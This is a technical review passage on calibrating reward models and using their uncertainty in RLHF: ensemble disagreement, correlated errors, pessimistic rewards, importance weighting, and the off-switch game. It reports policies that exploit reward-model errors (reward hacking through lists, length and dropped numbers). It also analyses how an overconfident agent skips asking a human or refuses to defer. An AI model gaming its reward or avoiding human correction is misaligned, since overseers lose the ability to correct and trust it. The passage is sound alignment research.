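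Ensemble members that share a network can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with only 20,480 trainable weights in total, and found that they disagreed about the same RewardBench pairs. The paper takes this as evidence of "meaningful variance in learned preferences". But disagreement is useful as a warning only if it is larger where the scores are less accurate, and the presence of disagreement alone doesn't show that it is.

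Adding members may not help much either. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the rise in rank correlation, from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and suggest that thousands might be enough. But a variance estimated from three numbers is very noisy, and adding members reduces this noise without making the members any less alike. If the noise explains the whole rise, the usual correction for noisy measurements gives a limit of about 0.37 for an ensemble of any size. This calculation is rough, since the correction wasn't designed for rank correlations, but it is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

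### How shared error reduces disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what an ensemble's disagreement can measure when its members make related mistakes. The derivation has three steps:

1. Put the members' scores on a common scale. Each score is then the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response.
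2. Let each of the J members have an error variance of σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², which gives σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).
3. Define disagreement as the average squared distance between a member's score and the ensemble mean. If the members have the same constant for the prompt, its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

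These two quantities always add up to σ². For a given σ², a rise in the correlation moves error out of the disagreement, where a developer can see it, and into the mean, where a policy can exploit it. With five members and σ² = 1:

| Average correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
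| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 more than quadruples the error variance of the ensemble's mean and cuts disagreement to a fifth of its original level. A developer who chose between these ensembles by their disagreement would pick the less accurate one. Adding members doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.8 even 100 members leave an error variance of 0.80.

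The table compares different ensembles, but a developer usually wants to compare responses within one ensemble, and disagreement can still be useful for that. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 everywhere but σ² is 1 on familiar responses and 4 on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement is then 0.16 on familiar responses and 0.64 on unfamiliar ones, while the error variance of the ensemble's mean is 0.84 and 3.36. Disagreement greatly underestimates the error variance, but it correctly ranks the unfamiliar responses as more error-prone. It works as a warning when the members' individual errors grow along with their shared ones.

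Optimization may not produce high disagreement where the ensemble's mean score is too high. If the members' errors are normally distributed with the same variances and correlation for every response, the error of the mean is statistically independent of the members' spread around the mean. Best-of-n sampling by the mean score will then select overestimates without selecting for higher disagreement, even when the members' errors are uncorrelated. Disagreement will rise only if the policy moves into regions where individual errors are generally larger, and a policy can gain reward from a shared error without entering those regions.

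### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the size of the shared error can't be worked out from the scores. For any function h of the response whose average is zero for each prompt, adding h to the true quality of every response and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error. The two changes cancel in each member's score, so the scores, their mean, their disagreement and anything else computed from them stay the same.

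For example, suppose all five ensemble members score a long response 3 and a short one 1, and the policy writes each half the time. If the true qualities are 3 and 1, the members make no errors. If the true qualities are instead 1 and 3, every member overrates the long response by two points and underrates the short one by two. The scores are the same and disagreement is zero in both cases.

The same substitution leaves a Bayesian head's uncertainty unchanged, because its formula includes the features but no measure of quality. The proof also explains why *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* has to assume its bound on the reward's error instead of deriving it.

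The proof shows that a developer needs something besides the scores, such as human labels, verified answers or a justified assumption about how errors are related. It doesn't show that disagreement is useless in practice, because it allows any pattern of true quality, including very implausible ones.

If researchers measure quality with a stronger reward model, any error in that model appears in every member's measured error and cannot be distinguished from error the members share. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, a noisy quality measure raised the estimate to as much as 1.626. Using two quality measures with independent errors kept it at about 0.62. This correction is hard to apply because two reward models can rarely be shown to have independent errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different families and found that the correlation between their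 scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Gold rewards in other experiments could have similar problems.

### Measurements on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated the errors were in an ensemble of four reward models (two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral). They used a Llama-based reward model as the standard of quality. On responses from each of two small language models, the ensemble was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The true number may be somewhat higher, because noise in the quality standard makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are.

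Averaging still helped. The response that a single DeBERTa model scored highest out of 32 was overrated by 1.19 points on a standardised scale for one language model and 1.27 for the other. Choosing by the four-member ensemble's mean score reduced this to 0.80 and 0.69. The quality lost by not picking the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The comparison covers only one single model and one group of four, so some of the gain could come from which models were in the group.

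A second test avoided both the imperfect quality measure and this confusion. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and tried all 31 combinations of five reward models on 32 attempts at each problem. On 120 test problems, selecting by the mean score of all five models gave a correct attempt 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The figures are low because only 3% of the attempts by the language model, which has 360 million parameters, were correct.

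These tests show how much error is left after averaging, but not whether disagreement was higher on the responses that the ensemble overrated. They therefore support the formula for the mean's error better than they support any conclusion about disagreement as a warning. The closest evidence on disagreement is an earlier, smaller test with two reward models, in which Afrin and Shihab fitted an error variance of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.65. These values predict a disagreement of 0.147, which is fairly close to the measured 0.176, but the comparison covers only the average level of disagreement, not which responses it occurs on.

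They also retested the idea of using disagreement to choose data. For three rounds, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs from either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. In three paired runs, a separate reward model scored the high-disagreement policies higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment can't distinguish a useful gain from a small loss, and it neither confirms nor contradicts Gleave and Irving's negative result.

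The theory's guarantees about selection need further assumptions. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate, excluding the constant for the prompt, is at most √(2v log n), where v is the error variance of the mean. For n = 100, that is 1.4 points when v is 0.20 and 2.8 when it is 0.84. The bound assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. It also assumes that the errors average zero on the responses being searched, and they warn that repeated policy training can violate this second assumption. A version that makes weaker assumptions about the error distribution gave no useful bound with 80 pairs of GSM8K responses, and they estimate a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

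### More disagreement closer to the training data

Distance from the training data is another possible warning sign, and one recent experiment suggests it can move in the opposite direction from disagreement. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimization, with increasingly strong penalties for moving away from the reference policy. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

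The distance measure compares the direction of a reward model's internal features for each response with the average direction for a sample of its training data. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, this distance fell by about 7%, from 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the three scores, rose by 16%, from 1.80 to 2.09.

One reason this can happen is that a response near the average of the training data may not be close to any actual example, and there may be few relevant comparisons nearby. The reward models were also trained on general-purpose preference data, which is a poor match for responses to mathematics problems.

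The evidence is thin, though. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three penalty strengths and one ensemble, and they report no repeated runs. Three points have a one-in-six chance of falling in perfect order in a given direction, so the paper's claim of statistical significance is wrong. According to the paper, distance was measured before the further training, but the disagreement figures appear with the results of that training, so the two measurements may describe different responses. The reward models' training loss also leaves an arbitrary constant unfixed for each prompt, which may account for part of the spread.

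The paper's explanation, that stronger penalties push responses out of the reward models' training distribution, also conflicts with its data, since the measured distance fell. The paper reports the correlation between disagreement and the gap between proxy and true reward only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", without numbers. The experiment is a reason not to treat distance and disagreement as interchangeable, but it can't show which better indicates error.

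### Where uncertainty does rise with error

The correlations Gleave and Irving measured are encouraging, since all were above zero and grew with ensemble size. Even a correlation of 0.36 could save some annotation effort if labels are expensive and nothing better is available.

Bayesian methods also have some support. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bayesian approximation to adapters rather than only to the final layer, and reports that the reward model's uncertainty is higher on inputs further from its training data. The higher uncertainty helps only if unfamiliar responses are also the ones the model overrates.

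The clearest positive evidence comes from networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, disagreement among ensemble members ranked errors fairly well in situations typical of the task. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training data. The predictions also drifted back towards the training data, while the real outcomes did not. Ensemble members can then agree because they all predict familiar outcomes, even though the situation is unfamiliar.

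*Biased Dreams* (2026) found a related failure in another family of these networks. Disagreement among ensemble members about each step stopped reflecting the total error as predictions ran further ahead, and the networks overestimated the reward. Earlier work had found that step-by-step uncertainty stayed informative in models that directly predict an agent's physical state, such as its joint positions. The difference suggests that the internal representation matters as well as the number of ensemble members.

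Reward models score whole responses instead of predicting one step after another, so these failures may not carry over. A remedy from *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* may transfer more easily. It gives equal weight to disagreement and to a separate measure of how well the training data covered the situation, and this combination ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone.

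## What happens when training or deference relies on reward uncertainty?

Penalising uncertain scores during training usually reduces overoptimization, but it can't stop a policy from exploiting errors that all the members of an ensemble share. Some of the benefit in published experiments comes from averaging several reward models, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by the final policy's performance, so there is little direct evidence on whether the uncertainty estimates were calibrated. Calibration matters more directly when an agent decides whether to ask a human, because understated uncertainty can make asking look worthless.

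### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores that k reward models give the same response:

- the mean of the k scores;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores;
- the variance rule, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

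Suppose one member of a five-member ensemble scores a response 3 and the other four score it 1, while all five score a second response 1.3. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.3. The second scores higher under the minimum, 1.3 to 1, and under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, 1.3 to 1.08.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large gold reward model labelled the training pairs and measured the quality of the final policy. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same pairs, differing only in the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues ran each experiment twice, once with the gold model's labels and once after swapping 25% of them to imitate disagreement between annotators.

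They first used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters. Without label noise, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance rule) raised the final gold reward about 30% above the average for a single reward model, and none overoptimized. With noise, the improvement was as high as 75%, and only the mean overoptimized.

Those percentages depend on the gold reward's zero point, which is arbitrary, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each ensemble's policy got a higher gold reward than a policy that used a single reward model, in five of the settings with label noise.

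| Optimization method | Reward model size | Mean | Variance rule (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement over a single reward model comes from averaging several models' scores, and penalizing disagreement among them adds 0.4 to 3.6 points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, although those win rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across the single models used as opponents.

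Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that it lowered gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during reinforcement learning. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance nearly tripled without label noise and grew about 2.5 times with it. When the policy trained with the variance rule (λ = 0.1) and label noise, the variance grew by only about 20%. The rise under the mean is evidence that disagreement can increase as a policy moves away from its starting point. The small rise under the variance rule is weaker evidence that the scores stayed accurate, because the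 policy was trained to keep disagreement low. The gold reward, a better check on accuracy, did improve. The study didn't measure the calibration of either the preference probabilities or the variance.

### Ensembles that differ from pretraining onwards

Every member of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained network, a weakness that Gleave and Irving had suspected in their own. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

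On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were nearly interchangeable. The largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4% on pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed about summaries that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from other runs gave them 2.35. (For summaries that nobody had selected, all three averages were 0.67.)

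Comparison with models from other pretraining runs therefore shows an overestimate of at least 0.53 points, while comparison with models from the same run shows only 0.25 points of it. A developer whose ensemble models differ only in fine-tuning would miss more than half of the overestimate that a more varied ensemble could detect, as well as any error common to all 25 models.

The more varied ensembles also chose better responses. In the table, a selected response wins if a larger T5 reward model scores it higher than a response from the reference policy. The reward models that made the selections all had 3 billion parameters.

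| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The plain mean did best here, so penalising disagreement brought no further gain. The more cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with smaller reward models.

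Pretraining diversity made a larger difference when the policy was under strong pressure. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the policy move further. Its score from the larger T5 model fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. (Both ensembles used the mean.)

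### Errors that every member shares

Even the pretraining ensembles rewarded some unwanted behaviour. During helpfulness training, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the preference data and were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer ways to be wrong, so all the reward models scored it higher, and ensembles hardly helped.

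In each case, training on the individual members produced the same kind of change as training on the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The larger T5 model, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, also missed some of the overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found more when they used a different language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. If a gold reward shares the ensemble's errors, it can't reveal them, and the ensemble looks safer than it is.

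Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles could eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. The training labels probably explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a reward model and swapped some at random, which doesn't introduce the systematic bias towards lists or long answers that human preferences can have. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy until it had roughly converged, which gave it more time to exploit the reward models' errors.

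Like Coste and colleagues, they measured accuracy, agreement between reward models and the quality of the policy, but not calibration.

### One formula for the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami and colleagues derived all of them from one formula in June 2026. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values, and replace it with

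effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability.

The formula comes from a game against an imaginary adversary, who replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

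minimum over Q of { average reward under Q + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives low scores more weight, especially when β is small.

Take ten reward models, eight of which score a response 2 while two score it −2. At β = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The adversary raises the share of the low scores from 20% to 93%.
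2. The average reward falls from 1.2 to −1.73.
3. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.27, which the adversary has to pay.
4. The effective reward is −1.73 + 1.27 = −0.46.

The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of this formula. As β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary's distribution closer to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. The variance rule is exact when p is normal, with λ = 1/(2β), and approximate otherwise.

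| β | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | −2 | −4.49 | −1.60 |

(The variance here divides by nine, one less than the number of members, as Hahami and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues divide by the full number, which would give −0.08 at β = 1.)

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives the response a reward of −4.49, which is far below the lowest score from any member, so no reweighting of the ten scores could produce it. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score, but it is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for ensembles of the usual size, because a few scores give little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough,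 with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

If all ten members wrongly give a bad response a score of 2, the mean and minimum are both 2, the variance is zero and the exact formula gives −β log(exp(−2/β)) = 2. Changing β or λ makes no difference. This is the simplest case of Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

The formula also doesn't determine whether a developer should be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues derive a second version, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. This version raises the reward of uncertain responses, giving 1.78 in the example. A developer who trusts the distribution p and wants only the highest expected quality should use the mean reward, since a policy's expected reward depends only on each response's mean. The case for pessimism is that p may be wrong, and optimization will push the policy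 toward responses where it is.

Hahami and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiments, say that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and they suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for miscalibration. Coste and colleagues' settings are consistent with that suggestion. Their main reinforcement learning runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for most methods. If the adversary's β equals the KL coefficient, as Hahami and colleagues assume for simplicity, λ should be 50, but Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. The two coefficients can differ, so this isn't a contradiction, but it shows that the theory has yet to predict a λ that works.

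### Uncertainty from the last layer

An ensemble of full reward models takes a lot of memory during reinforcement learning, since every member has to score every response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use one reward model and compute the uncertainty from its final features e:

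u = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

This is almost the formula for the Bayesian head described earlier. I and λ have the same meaning, and the added b sets the width of the interval around the score. The main difference is that the sum here covers every response in the preference data, instead of the differences between paired responses.

The difference matters for features that don't vary within pairs. If every response in the data is polite, politeness counts as familiar under M, even though the comparisons contain no information about how much people value it.

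Their training method, AdvPO, also applies the uncertainty differently from the variance rule. The variance rule penalises each response separately, whereas AdvPO finds the one set of scoring weights, within the interval, that is worst for the policy's responses as a whole. It measures those responses against a set of reference responses, such as ones that people preferred. Suppose a reward model's estimate of how much people value formality is uncertain, and a policy produces one formal response for every informal one. If the model overvalues formality, it overrates the formal responses and underrates the informal ones. A separate penalty lowers the reward of both, even though no single mistake about formality can make the model overrate both.

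Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's last-layer uncertainty tracked its error while a policy was exploiting it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, used a 13-billion-parameter model to provide the gold reward, and recorded samples every ten steps. On both of their datasets, the uncertainty rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward widened. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap. This test is more relevant than one on held-out pairs because the responses came from the policy being optimized.

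In theory, b comes from a chosen probability that the interval contains the true reward, but the researchers tried four values of b² and kept the one that stabilised the uncertainty late in training and gave the best reward on validation prompts. They didn't check how often the intervals contained the gold reward, so this still isn't a test of calibration.

A separate comparison used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged the final policies, and human annotators decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. AdvPO's summaries beat those from ordinary reinforcement learning on 75 of 100 prompts and lost on 18. When ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reference responses, AdvPO won 55 and lost 39, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement on summaries may therefore have come from the reference responses rather than the use of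 uncertainty.

### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble of LoRA adapters also saves memory, but its members tend to produce similar scores. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encourage the members to differ by stacking the adapters' weight matrices and rewarding a high nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. For weights of a given overall size, this sum is larger when the adapters point in different directions.

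During reinforcement learning, disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly at first and then barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. Disagreement among the diverse adapters rose more gradually throughout. Subtracting it from the reward eliminated overoptimization on summaries, as measured by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, however, an adapter ensemble lost to AdvPO on 84 of 100 summaries.

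Zhai and colleagues reported that, for reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ECE fell from 0.515 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.485 with diverse adapters, while accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.0%. Both ECEs are far higher than those in other studies, probably because of how they were calculated. The researchers rescaled the margins so that the largest matched a confidence of 0.99, which probably left most probabilities much closer to 0.5. They also binned pairs by the margin in favour of the labelled response. This is the pair-ordering mistake again, and with probabilities near 0.5 it gives an ECE close to 0.5 however well calibrated the model is. The small drop in ECE therefore isn't good evidence of better calibration.

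### Keeping the policy to supported responses

Dai and colleagues train the policy without estimating the reward's uncertainty. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), discourages the policy from writing unsupported responses, on which they had found the proxy reward model much less accurate.

Reinforcement learning often uses a value function, which predicts the final reward after each token. BSPO leaves most values unchanged but gives the lowest possible value to any token that has essentially no probability under a model of the reward model's training data. The policy then learns to avoid such tokens even if the reward model would score the finished response highly. In the paper's experiments, BSPO limited overoptimization better than the baselines.

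Because BSPO doesn't rely on disagreement, it can block strange responses that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but it can't block errors that need only familiar text. For example, lists made up about 8% of Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, so a policy could use lists in 50% of its responses without writing an unsupported token. BSPO can also rule out good responses that are unlike the data. Dai and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy and the policy's gold reward, but not calibration.

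### When should an agent ask a human?

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when an agent should defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the agent off if U is negative, so proposing the action is worth the average of max(U, 0).

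That average is never lower than the value of acting or switching off without asking, and it is strictly higher if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Asking helps because the agent might be wrong about U, so an agent that is certain of U gains nothing by asking.

If U is normally distributed with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the gain from asking instead of acting is

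σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an estimated value of 1:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and asking takes 0.01 worth of the human's time. The agent should ask, for a net gain of 0.073. If it reports a standard deviation of 0.25 instead, the gain from asking appears to be only 0.000002 before subtracting the human's time, so the agent acts without asking. Reporting a quarter of the true standard deviation shrinks the apparent gain by a factor of more than 40,000, so the agent would skip asking even if it took almost none of the human's time.

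An ensemble with shared errors could cause this kind of mistake. In the earlier example of five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean score has an error variance of 0.84, but the expected disagreement is only 0.16. An agent that used the disagreement as the error variance would report a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.92. With an estimated value of 1, it would calculate the gain from asking as 0.0008, when the real gain is 0.064.

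The estimate may also be too high if the agent chose the action because it scored well. If the action's average value is really 0 and the standard deviation is 1, asking gains 0.40. But an agent that estimates the average as 1 and the standard deviation as 0.25 calculates a gain of only 0.000002.

These figures assume that the agent cares only about the action's value to the human, that this value is normally distributed, that switching off is worth exactly 0 and, most importantly, that the human always knows whether the action is good. If the human makes the wrong choice at random in a share ε of cases, the gain at a mean and standard deviation of 1 falls to about 0.083 − 1.17ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes, and find that the incentive to defer depends on how uncertain the agent is compared with how reliable the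 human is. An overconfident agent therefore has a second reason not to defer. If it reports a standard deviation of 0.25, it would refuse to defer to anyone who was wrong more than about twice in a million decisions.

Overstated uncertainty is also harmful, though usually less dangerous than understated uncertainty. If the true standard deviation is 0.25 and the agent reports 1, it loses 0.01 for every question and gains almost nothing.

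The same decision arises when the expert is another model. Hahami and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who use a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language model. Such a system can save money by using the stronger model only when the reward model is uncertain, but the reward model's confident mistakes never reach the stronger model.

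## Can a reward model be kept calibrated as the policy changes?

A developer can probably keep a reward model roughly calibrated as the policy changes, but only by collecting new labels on the current policy's responses. Methods that reuse old labels work only while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Statistical guarantees have the same limit unless the developer restricts how far the policy can move.

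### Recalibrating without new labels

Surrogate calibration chooses a correction for unlabelled data by finding labelled data on which the model is about equally confident. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, developed it for image classifiers:

1. Take a labelled calibration set and make five more versions of it by pixelating the photographs more and more heavily.
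2. Fit a separate temperature to each of the six sets.
3. Compute the classifier's average confidence on the unlabelled target images.
4. Use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest.

A random 100 target images were enough for step 3. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with black-and-white sketches, the method lowered ECE from 0.223 to 0.107, while ordinary temperature scaling only reached 0.161. It did worse on Office-Home, where classifiers have to move between photographs, product pictures, clip art and artistic images. Average ECE there was 0.143 with the surrogate method and 0.140 with no correction at all. (Fitting one temperature to all six sets together gave 0.125.)

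Step 4 is the weak point for reward models. Heavy corruption lowers confidence, as LeVine and colleagues found with random word changes, but optimization raises it by increasing the policy's scores and therefore its margins over the reference policy. For example, a reward model's average confidence might be 0.85 on ordinary comparisons and fall towards 0.60 as a developer scrambles more words. On comparisons between an optimized policy's responses and the reference policy's, its average confidence might be 0.95 and its accuracy 65%. The surrogate set closest in average confidence is then the unscrambled one, so the developer would apply the ordinary temperature to the data that need the largest correction.

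### Reweighting old labels

Old labels contain some information about a new policy, because the reference policy occasionally writes the kinds of response that the new policy writes often. Importance weighting counts each labelled response in proportion to

w = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

so a response that has become three times as common counts three times. For any loss ℓ measured on each response, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, give the identity

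average of ℓ under π = average of w × ℓ under π_ref

With a suitable ℓ, a developer can estimate the reward model's error on the new policy's responses without labelling any of them. If both responses in a comparison come from the new policy, the comparison's weight is the product of the two responses' weights. The estimate assumes that people would judge the same pair the same way whichever policy wrote it, which seems reasonable.

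Researchers who work with images have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. In Salvador and colleagues' test on ImageNet-Sketch, two such methods raised ECE from 0.223 to 0.388 and 0.522. A developer of language models can avoid estimating the weights, because the old and new policies both assign a known probability to every response.

Even with exact weights, a few responses can end up with nearly all of the weight. The effective sample size,

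n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. For large samples it is about n / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two policies. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the same divergence to measure the shift from a reward model's training data to a policy's responses.

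Take the earlier example of a reference policy that writes plain, detailed and strange responses 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and suppose people have labelled 1,000 of its responses:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Weight of a strange response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.33 | 15 | 323 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.8 | 72 | 19 |

At β = 0.5, about ten strange responses carry 72% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on ten labels.

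Reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further than this. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size is n × e^(−2 KL), so at a KL divergence of 5 nats, 100,000 labels have an effective sample size of about five. Long responses can have extreme weights because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more probable, the whole response gets a weight of about 17,000. A kind of response that never appears in the labelled data contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it has become.

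### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

New labels on the current policy's responses don't need importance weights, and they cover whatever the policy has recently learned to write. Bai and colleagues did roughly this in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons.

Checking calibration takes more labels than one might expect. If a reward model is right on a share p of the comparisons in a bin, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy:

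| Comparisons in the bin | Standard error | Average gap if calibration is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 percentage points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 0.8 points |

As the last column shows, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 with 100 comparisons in each bin. A developer who saw ECE rise from 0.03 to 0.05 between two checkpoints would have little reason to believe that the model's calibration had changed.

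Once the new comparisons are labeled, the easiest fix is to fit a new temperature. Suppose the reward model's confidence is 0.9 on the current policy's comparisons but its accuracy is only 58%, about the accuracy Dai and colleagues measured on unsupported responses. Dividing the reward margins by 6.8 makes the confidence match the accuracy. But best-of-n sampling would still select the same bad responses, and in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the only effect would be to keep the policy closer to the reference. To change which responses score highest, the developer has to retrain the reward model on the new comparisons.

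Active learning could reduce the number of comparisons needed for retraining by selecting the most informative ones. Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random selection, but Zhou and Biyik had better results in simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in only 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates them after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It doesn't revisit old comparisons, so training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble. This could help when the policy, and therefore the relevant data, keeps changing.

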